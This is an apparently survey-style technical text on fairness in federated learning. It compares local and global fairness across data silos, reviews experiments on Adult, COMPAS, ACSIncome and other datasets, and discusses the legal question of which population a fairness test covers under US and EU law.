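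The corrections have to come after the models are combined, because averaging spoils calibration within each group just as it does overall. Reliable corrections also need enough data from the smallest group, and women at one small bank may be too few. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on the number of records needed grows with 1/γ⁶, where γ is the minimum share of the population in any listed group. Halving γ therefore multiplies that bound by 64, although they also derive a better one.

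*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found subgroup errors that whole-population calibration missed in most of its tests, which used census records and data from a 1998 prediction contest. It also found that measures of these errors are mostly noise unless they allow for the uncertainty in each subgroup.

Calibration at several silos may also help when a new one joins. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) reports that tuning models to be calibrated on several populations at once improved their performance on unseen populations. The supporting theory covers only linear models with unlimited data and does not address demographic groups.

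### Individual fairness

Dwork and Ilvento express individual fairness with a measure d of how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. The difference between their chances of approval may not exceed d:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ d(u,v), for all people u and v

This condition does not involve group shares. If it holds for every possible pair, it still holds when a bank grows or a new one joins. Averaging two models also preserves it. If each model's predictions for u and v differ by at most d(u,v), the averaged predictions do too, because the difference between averages is at most the average of the differences.

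Checking only pairs of people within each silo can miss unequal treatment of similar people in different silos. Suppose everyone at one bank earns less than $40,000 and everyone at another earns more. A model that gives the first bank's customers a 20% chance of approval and the second's an 80% chance treats everyone alike within each bank, but the chances of two people who earn $39,900 and $40,100 differ by 60 percentage points. Averaging the banks' models has the same problem if each bank tests only its own model on its own customers. One bank's model may give similar scores to two similar customers, while another bank's model, never tested on such people, scores them 0.05 and 0.95.

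*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that it is difficult to compare people across silos whose features do not overlap. Even within one organisation, people may disagree about who is similar. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) says individual fairness is hard to use in practice because no distance measure suits every application. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) notes that human judgements of similarity can introduce bias.

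One reply is to learn the similarity measure from simple comparisons. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from answers to questions such as "is person i more similar to person j or person k?" In the experiments, models that were fair by the estimated measure were similarly fair by the true one. This method assumes that a true measure exists, and two banks may not share one.

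Averaging can preserve fairness despite some disagreement of this kind. If one bank's model is fair to all pairs by its measure d₁ and another's is fair to all pairs by d₂, the equal average of their predictions is fair by (d₁ + d₂)/2. If one bank considers two applicants identical and the other places them 0.2 apart, their averaged predictions can differ by at most 0.1.

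## Experiments with locally fair training on divided data

Locally fair training can leave a shared model unfair overall in two ways. Averaging may undo the silos' corrections, or the model may be fair at every silo and still have a global gap, as at the college. Most experiments report only the global gap, so the way the researchers divided the data matters.

A common method splits one dataset across silos, giving them different proportions of men and women but assigning people at random within each sex. The men and women at each silo are then random samples of all the men and all the women, so a shared model approves about the same share of each sex at every silo. Every local gap therefore equals the global gap, apart from sampling noise. Such a split cannot reproduce the college example, however uneven the proportions, because that example needs approval rates that differ between silos.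 If locally fair training leaves a global gap on such data, it has also left the same gap within each silo.

### Early results on four benchmark datasets

Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. The real datasets were Adult, which contains census data; COMPAS, which covers 7,214 criminal defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend; and Bank, which has 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. They split Adult between two silos, COMPAS between two silos by age, and Bank between three by loan decision. They split the 5,000 synthetic records at random within each group, giving three silos 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 20%, 40% and 40% of the other.

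Each silo used FairBatch to train its model for statistical parity. FairBatch repeatedly measures the gap during training and adjusts the weight of each combination of group and outcome in the loss. The table gives the largest difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. All figures are averages over five runs. With two groups, the difference between their approval rates is one to two times the figure shown.

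| | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 40.6 (88.6%) | 15.3 (82.9%) | 16.7 (65.5%) | 2.6 (89.8%) |
| Federated averaging with locally fair training | 30.5 (82.3%) | 12.3 (80.1%) | 5.9 (59.5%) | 1.7 (89.3%) |
| One-off ensemble of locally fair models | 24.8 (72.7%) | 3.4 (82.5%) | 8.8 (62.0%) | 1.4 (89.2%) |
| Pooled fair training | 2.8 (72.6%) | 1.0 (81.4%) | 3.6 (61.6%) | 0.0 (88.3%) |

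Locally fair training lowered the average disparity on all four datasets. On the synthetic data and Adult, it removed at most a quarter of the disparity, while pooled fair training removed more than 90%. The improvement on Adult may be due to chance, since the result varied by about 7 points from run to run. The largest improvement was on COMPAS, but accuracy there fell by 6 points, to below that of pooled fair training.

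The perfect score on Bank is less impressive than it looks, because a model that predicts refusal for everyone would match it. About 88.3% of the customers in the original data turned down the bank's offer, so such a model would be 88.3% accurate and have no gap, the same result as pooled fair training.

The synthetic result is the most informative because the data were split randomly within groups. With that split, a shared model that was fair at every silo would have been fair overall, even though the group shares were uneven. The remaining disparity of 30.5 points must therefore have been present inside the silos as well. Locally fair training failed there because averaging did not produce a locally fair model, not because local fairness does not carry over. The training schedule may have contributed, since the silos made 30 passes over their own data between averages, with only 10 rounds,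 and so had plenty of time to drift.

Results with other numbers of silos were worse. On synthetic data, locally fair training raised the disparity from 36.0 to 42.9 points with two silos and from 38.2 to 49.1 points with four. With four silos, accuracy averaged 61% and varied by 37 points between runs, so some runs did worse than giving everybody the same answer.

### A one-off ensemble beat repeated averaging on Adult

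Zeng and colleagues' theory ranks federated averaging above a one-off ensemble of locally fair models, but on Adult the ensemble had a much lower disparity (3.4 points against 12.3) and was more accurate. The gap was probably not specific to neural networks, since the disparities were 3.2 and 9.8 points with logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. The ensemble also had the lower average disparity on the synthetic data and on Bank, and did worse only on COMPAS.

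These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns exact solutions, because a few rounds of neural network training may not come close to one. But a federation choosing between the two methods cannot rely on the theorem's ranking of them.

### A fairness penalty with even and uneven silos

Hamman and Dutta tested a simpler correction on Adult, with two silos. Each silo added a penalty for its own statistical parity gap to its training loss, and federated averaging did the rest. They set the penalty low enough to keep accuracy similar. The results are in bits:

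| Division of the data | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexes spread evenly | 0.0359 | 0.0062 | 0.0359 | 0.0062 |
| Mostly women at one silo, mostly men at the other | 0.0014 | 0.0110 | 0.0431 | 0.0626 |
| Silos sorted by sex and income together | 0.1761 | 0.0935 | 0.0317 | 0.0418 |

When the sexes were spread evenly, the penalty cut the largest possible parity gap from about 25 percentage points to about 10, according to the formula that links bits to percentage points.

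With mostly women at one silo and mostly men at the other, global disparity rose by almost half. All of it was redundant disparity, the kind that differences between silos could account for. Local disparity, which the penalty was meant to reduce, also rose. There was almost none to correct at the start, much like at the silo in Zeng and colleagues' example that did damage by removing a gap of 0.1 points. Small samples may also have contributed. If 10% of a silo's records belong to one sex, a training batch of 64 contains about six of them, and a gap estimated from six people is mostly noise.

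The two silos probably also differed in something besides their shares of men and women that affected the model's decisions, such as income or occupation. If the split had been random within each sex, with 90% women at one silo and 90% men at the other, a model that approves 26% of men and 7% of women would have a global disparity of about 0.042 bits, close to the reported figure. But its local disparity would be about 0.018 bits, more than ten times the reported 0.0014. This makes the case a better test of whether local fairness carries over to the combined data, but a poorer test of the effect of uneven shares alone.

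In the last division, one silo held mainly men who earned more than $50,000 and women who earned less, and the other held mainly the reverse. The penalty increased global disparity, but local disparity fell by almost half, which a bank that cares about its own customers would count as a success. Hamman and Dutta describe the penalty as making disparities worse here too, but this is true only of global disparity.

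Further runs without any penalty show that global disparity can be misleading in such cases. As the division went from shuffled to fully sorted, local disparity rose from 0.040 to 0.164 bits while global disparity fell from 0.037 to 0.015 bits, and accuracy hardly changed. No real pair of organisations would divide people this neatly by sex and income, so these figures show only what is possible. The results for the penalty also include no measure of how much they vary between runs.

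### Local and global correction as group shares diverge

An early comparison, *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021), varied how unevenly the two sexes were spread across silos. It divided the Adult dataset at random within each sex and trained logistic regression models, averaging results over 20 runs. Smaller values of a parameter α make the split more uneven. In one example at α = 0.1, one of the five silos had 29,839 people from one group and 128 from the other, and another had 203 and 4,196. The segregation measure D is 0.94 for that example and 0.18 for a similar one at α = 10.

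They compared two versions of reweighting, which gives each training record the weight

P(A=a) × P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y)

Combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated therefore count for more. In local reweighting, each silo calculates these probabilities from its own records. In global reweighting, the server calculates them from counts that all the silos report. The table gives equal opportunity gaps across all the data, in percentage points, where a positive gap favours men:

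| | α = 0.1 (most uneven) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 (even) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Local reweighting | 6.5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Global reweighting | 3.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

Local and global reweighting worked about equally well when the silos were similar. In the most uneven setting, local reweighting left a gap more than twice as large as global reweighting did, but still removed most of the original gap.

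The formula explains the difference. In one division of Adult, 11% of the women and 31% of the men earned more than $50,000. If a third of the people are women, 24% of everyone earns that much, so global reweighting gives each high-earning woman a weight of 0.24/0.11, or 2.2. At a silo where 95% of the people are women, only 12% earn that much, and local reweighting gives the same woman a weight of 0.12/0.11, or 1.1. When most women are at silos with few men, local reweighting gives most of them almost no correction.

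In a silo with only one group, local reweighting sets every weight to 1. Ezzeldin and colleagues tested this case with two silos of women and three of men. As expected, local reweighting did about as well as no correction. Global reweighting reduced the gap by 15%, a smaller reduction than in the table.

Two other results weaken the case for global correction. On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, neither version changed the gap by more than 0.6 points at any setting. On Adult at the most uneven setting, the best of three local methods left a statistical parity gap of 10.7 points, against 12.3 for global reweighting. Every method was tuned for equal opportunity, however, not for statistical parity. The tuning also kept the settings with the smallest equal opportunity gaps, which probably makes all the figures in the table look slightly better than they should.

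### States and hospital jobs as silos

Natural divisions avoid the limitation of random ones, because people of the same group can differ from place to place. Ezzeldin and colleagues treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 silos in ACSIncome, the successor to Adult that Ding and colleagues built from newer census surveys. The task was again to predict who earns more than $50,000. The silos ranged from 3,064 records in Wyoming to 195,665 in California, and from 26% white in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont.

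Local reweighting did not reduce either fairness gap. The equal opportunity gap between white and other people was 6.2 points with plain federated averaging and 6.6 with local reweighting, and the statistical parity gap rose from 10.2 to 10.6. Accuracy was 80% in both cases. The increases in the gaps are too small to establish that local reweighting does harm, but it did not produce the large improvement seen on Adult.

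The other natural division gave the opposite result. It used data from nurses at a large Los Angeles hospital who wore sensors such as Fitbits. The model predicted whether someone was more stressed than usual that day. The three silos were registered nurses on day shifts, registered nurses on night shifts, and nursing assistants. Local reweighting cut the equal opportunity gap between men and women from 19.9 points to 6.4, and the statistical parity gap from 16.6 to 4.1.

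Group shares may be one reason it worked. Women made up 82%, 77% and 61% of the three silos' records, which gives a D of only 0.14. The result is uncertain because there were only 1,560 records. The model was also barely useful, since it was 56.7% accurate and predicting that nobody was stressed would have been about 53% accurate.

### Whether unfairness spreads between silos

When an organisation joins a federation, it replaces a model trained only on its own records with one influenced by every member. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) studied whether this exposes the organisation to other members' unfairness. They used plain federated averaging, with no fairness correction, so their results describe the problem that locally fair training has to solve.

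Their 51 silos were again the states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. There were three tasks: predicting income, public health insurance and employment. For each task they compared three models: one that each silo trained alone, one trained on all the data pooled, and the federated one. These are the statistical parity gaps at the silos, averaged over all 51, in percentage points:

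| | Silo's own model | Pooled training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 32.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Income, by sex | 16.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Health insurance, by race | 10.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Employment, by race | 28.7 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| Employment, by sex | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Chance probably inflates the race figures, because they compare the most and least favoured of several groups, some of which are very small in a test set of 2,000.

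Chang and Shokri emphasise the income results, where the federated model was less fair than the pooled one. They conclude that the training algorithm itself adds bias, and found a similar pattern with five other federated algorithms. The table supports a narrower conclusion. For income by sex, joining the federation raised the average gap by 5.0 points, but pooling the data raised it by 3.6, so most of the increase came from learning from other states' data and the algorithm can account for only 1.4 points. On health insurance and employment, the federated model was fairer than the silos' own models and about as fair as the pooled one. Accuracy improved on every task, by between 3 and 6 points.

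The effect of joining differed widely between silos, which the averages do not show. In the income task, joining tended to produce a fairer model for silos whose own models had large gaps and a less fair one for silos whose gaps were small. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a silo's original gap and its benefit. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since the benefit is the original gap minus the new one. If the federated model had the same gap in every silo, the correlation would be perfect even if no silo had influenced another.

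A more direct test supports their explanation. In each round, they recalculated the average without one silo's update and measured how the gaps at the other silos changed. The model tended to become fairer for the other silos when the omitted silo had a large gap of its own, and less fair when it had a small one. Each test removes a silo for only one round, so it does not establish how the final model would have turned out if that silo had never joined. During training, the silo with the smallest gap made the model fairer in its local steps, but the server's averaging then undid the improvement.

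They also looked for which parameters produced the unfairness. Updates from silos with large gaps made the predictions depend more on the sensitive attribute, mainly by enlarging a small set of parameters, about 6% of the total in some experiments. Averaging then passed these larger parameters on to every silo. Rescaling them could shrink the gap to 5 points while lowering accuracy by 0.6%, or widen it to 96 points while lowering accuracy by 11%. A few parameters therefore strongly affected the gap in these small two-layer networks, but the same may not be true of larger models.

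### Silos with gaps against different groups

The early experiments assume that every silo has the same kind of unfairness. But one hospital's model may disadvantage an ethnic group while another's disadvantages women, and a correction for sex would not address the ethnic bias. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library and benchmark datasets for such cases.

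One benchmark was built from the ACSIncome data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico, with each treated as a separate silo. Records were removed until a model trained on any one silo alone had a gap of more than 9 points for sex or race. The larger gap was by sex in 22 of the 51 silos and by race in the other 29. The silos follow real geographic boundaries, but the size of the gaps is partly a result of removing records.

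Plain federated averaging increased the gaps by sex and by race at most silos, compared with the silos' own models. This agrees with Chang and Shokri's result for income by sex. Heilmann and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the gap by sex. PUFFLE, which adds a penalty during each silo's training with a target gap of 5 points, reduced the gap by sex at every silo but increased the gap by race compared with the silos' own models. Local reweighting by sex had a similar effect. The silos whose main problem was race therefore gained less from taking part than the others.

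Some of the change in the gaps may come from switching to a different kind of model, which weakens the comparison. The silos' own models were collections of decision trees built with XGBoost, while federated averaging needs a model with parameters it can average.

Treating race as two categories hides further differences between silos. In another version of the benchmark with five categories, the group with the largest gap was African-American in 9 silos, Asian in 2, Native American or Alaska Native in 16, and "other" in 24. A correction for the group with the largest gap across the federation would miss the largest gap in many states.

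In 2025, Corbucci and colleagues examined the benefits of joining a federation. According to Heilmann and colleagues' summary of that work, a shared model can be both less fair and less accurate than the models that silos train alone, and correcting unfairness across the federation as a whole can harm silos whose fairness problem is not the common one. A silo that would get a less fair and less accurate model has no obvious benefit from taking part. In Chang and Shokri's experiments, by contrast, accuracy rose on all three census tasks.

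### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training again from a different starting point produces a different model, even with the same silos and method. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly the same performance a Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) extends the idea to federations, where models that perform equally well on average may differ in performance at individual silos.

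In one example, two models differ in accuracy by 0.1 points at a silo with 1,000 records, by 0.1 at one with 500, and by 0.3 at another with 500. The average difference, weighted by number of records, is 0.15 points. If the federation ignores differences of up to 0.2, the models count as equally good overall, but not at the last silo. A stricter definition requires the models to be equally good at a chosen share of the silos. A third definition lets each silo keep its own list of equally good models.

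To see how much the definitions matter, Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 shared models for each set-up, mostly with 20 silos. They used Dutch and American census data and images of handwritten digits, and varied the starting parameters, the number of rounds and how many silos took part in each round. More models qualified when they were judged by their average accuracy than when 60%, 75% or 90% of the silos had to agree. The models that qualified by average accuracy also contradicted one another on more individual decisions.

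Models in such a set can also differ in how fairly they treat a particular group. A federation that deploys the model with the highest average accuracy may be setting its level of fairness by accident, when another model would have been almost as accurate and suited some silos better. Heilmann and colleagues propose letting silos choose from the set with fairness in mind. The practical value of this proposal is still uncertain, because they present their experiments as illustrations of the definitions and training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation.

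The same variation is a reason for caution about the earlier experiments, because the result of a single run, or an average of five, may depend as much on the starting parameters as on the method.

### How much rests on income data

Adult appears in three of the four early studies, and its successor, ACSIncome, appears in most of the later experiments. Nobody in these datasets applied for anything, so an "approval" is only a prediction of high income. The other real datasets broaden the evidence a little, but COMPAS is small and the Bank results leave little room for a gap.

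These experiments also do not divide data between actual banks or hospitals. The Bank records come from one bank, and the nurses all worked at one hospital. States have real differences, but they are not organisations that choose their customers or keep records in their own way. Heilmann and colleagues built artificial datasets because they found real federated datasets in which silos have conflicting biases to be exceedingly rare.

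Chang and Shokri's table shows that it is risky to generalise from the income task. Joining the federation widened the average gap between men and women when the model predicted income, but narrowed it when the model predicted health insurance or employment. The silos, the number of records at each and the type of network were the same for all three tasks.

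## Which population a fairness requirement should cover

When a model can't be both locally and globally fair without losing more accuracy than the silos will accept, or can't be both at all, someone has to choose which kind of fairness to require. Better measurement doesn't settle the choice, because the local and global figures can both be correct. Two people can agree that a college accepts men and women equally in each department but far fewer women than men overall, and still disagree about whether the college is unfair.

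### The case for a local requirement

Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, make the case with a hospital system that wants to predict which COVID-19 patients will die. The hospitals serve different mixes of patients. Fairness at each hospital matters, they argue, because that is where doctors will use the model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

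1. Each organisation applies the model only to its own applicants or patients.
2. The right comparison for an applicant is with the other people whom the same organisation judged.
3. The organisation answers for its decisions and can change them, for instance by moving its cut-off.
4. A model can be fair overall and unfair at one organisation.

If all four hold, a global test is not enough, and each organisation needs its own. Cui and colleagues therefore give each organisation its own tolerance, which they call a fairness budget. They treat the budgets as given, so someone still has to decide why one hospital may have a larger gap than another. They also point out that some model always meets every budget, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap anywhere. However, a model that meets every budget may be useless.

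There is also a practical argument, because organisations often join a federation by choice and expect to benefit. *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) describes a hypothetical federation of 20 organisations, 15 of which get better models by joining. The other five might still think the federation worthwhile if they could see how much they had helped the rest, but organisations rarely share such figures. If different silos disadvantage different groups, the majority may also dominate the federation's shared objective. The paper adds that an organisation's decision to join ultimately affects the people in its data. The organisation's interest in a better model is therefore only a rough guide to what its patients or customers are owed.

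The main objection is to premise 2. If injustice put men and women in different silos, comparing a woman only with the men who reached the same silo ignores that injustice. Suppose the bank with the highest approval rate closes its branches in districts where most applicants are women. Every bank may treat its remaining applicants equally, but women now get fewer loans. A bank could even deliberately meet a fairness requirement applied within each silo by splitting into two subsidiaries and sending most women to the one that approves few people, with no gap between men and women at either.

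### The case for a global requirement

The argument for global fairness is that the silos train one model together, and the model's effects on a group add up across silos. For example, women's access to credit in a region depends on how many women get loans from all the banks combined. Some gaps appear only in the total, so no single bank can find them. On this view, banks that create a model jointly should also jointly check its effects on everyone.

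Duan and colleagues describe a setting where this is persuasive, in which one network runs a city's clinics and each clinic serves its own neighbourhood. They want fairness both in each clinic and across the network, and they describe fairness to everyone the network serves as a legal requirement. None of the laws discussed below imposes it in those terms.

A global requirement used alone can be met even when each organisation discriminates. In Hamman and Dutta's example, a model approves only men at one lender and only women at another. The totals for men and women are equal, but a woman refused at the first lender gains nothing when the second lender approves somebody else. How serious this is depends on whether she can go elsewhere. If every man and woman applied to both lenders, each would get one loan, but a patient in an emergency cannot try a second hospital.

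The silos may also be unable to meet a global requirement. At the college, Department A has 20 places and Department B has 80. Even if A gave all its places to women and B accepted all ten women who applied, the college would accept 30% of the women and 70% of the men, a gap of 40 points, and A would accept no men. Moving 30 places from B to A would close the gap, because each department could then accept half of its men and half of its women. But only someone in charge of both departments can do that. A college or a hospital network has such a person, but a group of competing banks usually doesn't.

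### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a statistic that makes the disagreement precise. They compare women's share of the people refused with women's share of the people accepted. Demographic disparity exists if women's share of the refused is higher, which happens exactly when women have a lower acceptance rate than men. Conditional demographic disparity is the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as a grade average. With A = 0 for women, it exists when

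P(A=0 | Ŷ=0, R=r) > P(A=0 | Ŷ=1, R=r)

Having no disparity in either direction is the same as having no local gap if the condition R is the silo, and the same as having no global gap if there is no condition. Choosing a population therefore means deciding whether to accept the silo as an explanation for the difference.

Wachter and colleagues apply the measure to the six largest departments at Berkeley:

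| | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 32% | 46% |
| Conditional on department | 42% | 40% |

The second row averages the departments' figures, weighting each department by its number of applicants. Adjusting for department turns the disparity into a small one in women's favour, as in Freedman and colleagues' calculation.

The measure cannot show whether Berkeley should be allowed to make that adjustment. Wachter and colleagues leave courts and regulators to decide which attributes to condition on and how much disparity is too much, because developers lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They recommend reporting the size of the disparity as well as a significance test, since a trivial difference can become statistically significant when a system is applied to millions of people.

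Opposite biases in different silos can cancel out in the average, as they can in the within-silo part of Kitagawa's split. For the two lenders, one approving only women and the other only men, women average 50% of the approved and 50% of the refused. Wachter and colleagues prefer the average when there is no prior reason to suspect bias in a particular group, because small groups show gaps by chance. A federation should publish both the average and each silo's figure.

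### What sends people to each silo

Whether the department is a legitimate reason for the college's gap depends on how men and women came to apply to different departments.

If men and women choose different departments simply because they prefer different subjects, each department can fairly defend itself with its own figures. But if the college's advisers steer women towards Department A, the choice of department is part of the unfair treatment, and conditioning on it would hide what the audit should find. The case is harder if Department B requires a mathematics course that fewer girls than boys have the chance to take at school. The college did not cause that difference, but it could drop the requirement or teach the course itself.

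All three stories produce the same table of applications and acceptances, so an auditor can't tell them apart by any calculation on that table, conditional or otherwise. The auditor needs evidence about how people reached the silo. For banks, this includes where they have branches, whom they advertise to, who refers customers to them and which eligibility rules deter people from applying.

The differences in approval rates between silos also need explaining. One hospital might offer a treatment less often because its patients are less ill, which is a medical reason for the difference. Or it might be unable to afford the equipment, which isn't a medical reason, even if the hospital treats all its own patients alike.

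This is a reason to set different fairness requirements for different federations. Competing banks each control their own decisions, so each can be held to a local standard. The global figure is then most useful as a warning to ask where the banks open branches and how they advertise. When one body runs all the silos, as in a hospital network, it can move money and places between them, so it has much less excuse for a global gap.

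### Fair totals as a defence in American law

The closest American precedent is the Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). It concerns disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. Connecticut required a written test for employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the 259 White candidates. Four Black employees who failed sued. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the White candidates (13.5%). It argued that this overall result, which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

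The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race or sex. The majority read this as protecting each employee rather than the group as a whole. The state could not justify a discriminatory test by treating other Black employees well, but it could still defend the test by showing that the test measured skills the job required.

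Justice Powell's dissent in *Teal* makes the best case for looking at totals. He argued that because the employees had used group figures from one stage to prove discrimination, the state should be able to answer with group figures from the whole process. This argument is weaker for a federation, because the totals in *Teal* described the same candidates going through one employer's process, while a second bank's approvals concern different people.

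The decision is therefore a reason not to excuse a local gap because the global figure is fair. But it concerns successive stages at one employer, so it applies to separate organisations only by analogy. It also doesn't settle the opposite case, in which every organisation is fair but the combined result is not.

Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing it (Executive Order 14281). In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo with the stronger argument that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal a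 statute, so employees can still sue. States and cities can also enforce their own rules.

### New York's rules on other employers' data

New York City has a rule on almost exactly this question, but only for hiring and promotion. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for these decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Employers must publish the result, called the impact ratio, but the rules set no minimum.

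The audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. An employer that already uses the tool therefore can't rely on an audit that leaves out its own applicants, but the rules don't require a separate result for them. The sample audit in the rules pools data from several employers and reports that the tool selected 48% of men and 47% of women, with no breakdown by employer.

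Pooling can mislead by hiding a disparity or by showing one that no single employer has. If the two banks that each approved women 5 points less often than men were employers, their impact ratios for women would be 0.90 and 0.94, but the pooled ratio would be 1.00. If the college's departments were employers, each would have a ratio of 1.00, but the pooled ratio would be 0.35. An employer with three years of sufficient data may choose between an audit of its own data and a pooled audit that includes its data, so it could publish whichever looks better.

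Pooling can also remove a small group from the impact ratios, because an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the audit data. Suppose 10 of one employer's 100 applicants are Native American, and so are 20 of the 1,900 applicants at the other employers. The group is 10% of the first employer's applicants but only 1.5% of the pool, so an auditor using the pooled data could leave it out. The published summary must still include the group's number of applicants and selection rate, but only for the pool.

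The rules apply to a tool however its developers trained it and contain nothing specific to federated learning, but two provisions would affect a federation of employers. The first bars anyone involved in developing or using the tool from auditing it, which would rule out the federation's members. The second requires the employer to give the auditor "historical data". The rules don't specify whether counts by group would be enough, which matters to organisations that joined a federation to avoid handing over records.

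The law is still part of the city's approach to AI. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department that wrote the rules, though this prediction is about the department's work in general.

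### The reach of a decision in European law

Courts in the European Union compare the people whom the disputed rule could affect. Wachter and colleagues trace this approach to *Allonby*, a 2004 judgment of the European Court of Justice. The defendant is the "single source" that is responsible for the inequality and could restore equal treatment. *Allonby* involved two organisations, a college and an agency, and a lecturer who worked at the college through the agency could not compare her pay with that of a man whom the college employed directly.

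A bank that sets its own cut-offs looks like its own source, which suggests a local comparison. If the federation's contract required all members to use one model with one cut-off, a claimant could argue that the federation is the single source. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about large online companies. When Amazon advertises a job, the comparison might cover the whole world, the people who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

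European courts have also applied different tests to the populations they choose. Wachter and colleagues find that in many judgments, courts in effect check whether the protected group is a majority of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. This test was workable in early cases about sex, where each group was about half the population, but it fails in a silo with few women. If Department B rejected all ten women and 20 of its 90 men, women would be only a third of those rejected, so the department would pass despite accepting no women and 78% of the men. Wachter and colleagues recommend that courts directly compare the group's share of those who lose out with its share of those who benefit, as demographic disparity does.

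An organisation that loses this comparison can still justify its rule by showing that the rule is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Withholding figures is risky because refusing to provide relevant information can itself shift the burden of proof to the organisation. Banks that keep their records separate for privacy would therefore benefit from keeping group counts that they can disclose.

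Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring and hiring tools, to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must suit the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the particular place and setting, which favours local checks. But the provider may meet the standard with a combination of datasets, which would let a federation rely on its pooled data even if one silo's data were unrepresentative. The article sets no limit, local or global, on the gap between groups in a model's decisions.

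Article 10 also lets providers process specially protected data, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to more systems and organisations. It also proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A recital in the Act mentions training without copying data between parties, but only as a way to protect privacy.

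Title VII, the New York rules and Article 10 do not specify which population a fairness test should cover when separate organisations train a model together. By analogy with *Teal* and *Allonby*, each organisation would probably answer for its own decisions. There might be nobody legally responsible for a gap that exists only across organisations.

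## Training for global fairness with shared group statistics

A server cannot compute the global gap from local gaps alone, so the main remedy is for each silo to report its contribution to the global gap. The server adds up the contributions, and the silos train to reduce the total.

### Dividing the global gap among the silos

Let a_k be the fraction of silo k's people who are approved women, and c_k the fraction who are approved men. Let b and d be the fractions of women and men in the whole federation, and w_k silo k's share of all the people. Then

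women's overall rate − men's overall rate = Σ_k w_k × F_k, where F_k = a_k/b − c_k/d

The term F_k, from Wang and colleagues, divides a_k and c_k by the federation's proportions of women and men, so the terms add up to the global gap. A local gap would divide them by the silo's own proportions.

Each of the college's departments has 100 applicants. Half of all the applicants are women, so b and d are both 0.5:

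| | Accepted women, as a fraction of applicants | Accepted men, as a fraction of applicants | F_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 |
| Department B | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.16 − 1.44 = −1.28 |

The departments are equally large, so the total is the simple average of 0.32 and −1.28, which is −0.48. This is the true gap, with women 48 points behind.

A single F_k does not measure fairness. Department A's figure of 0.32 reflects only that most of the women apply there, not that the department favours women. Department B's figure is below −1, which is impossible for a real gap.

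### FedGFT: a penalty on the total

Wang and colleagues use this sum in a training method called FedGFT. Each silo minimises

its usual loss + λ × C × F_k

where λ sets the importance of fairness and C is a number that the server sends to every silo. In the simplest version, C is +1 if women are ahead overall and −1 if they are behind. If the penalty is the square of the gap, C is twice the gap, so the pressure eases as the gap closes.

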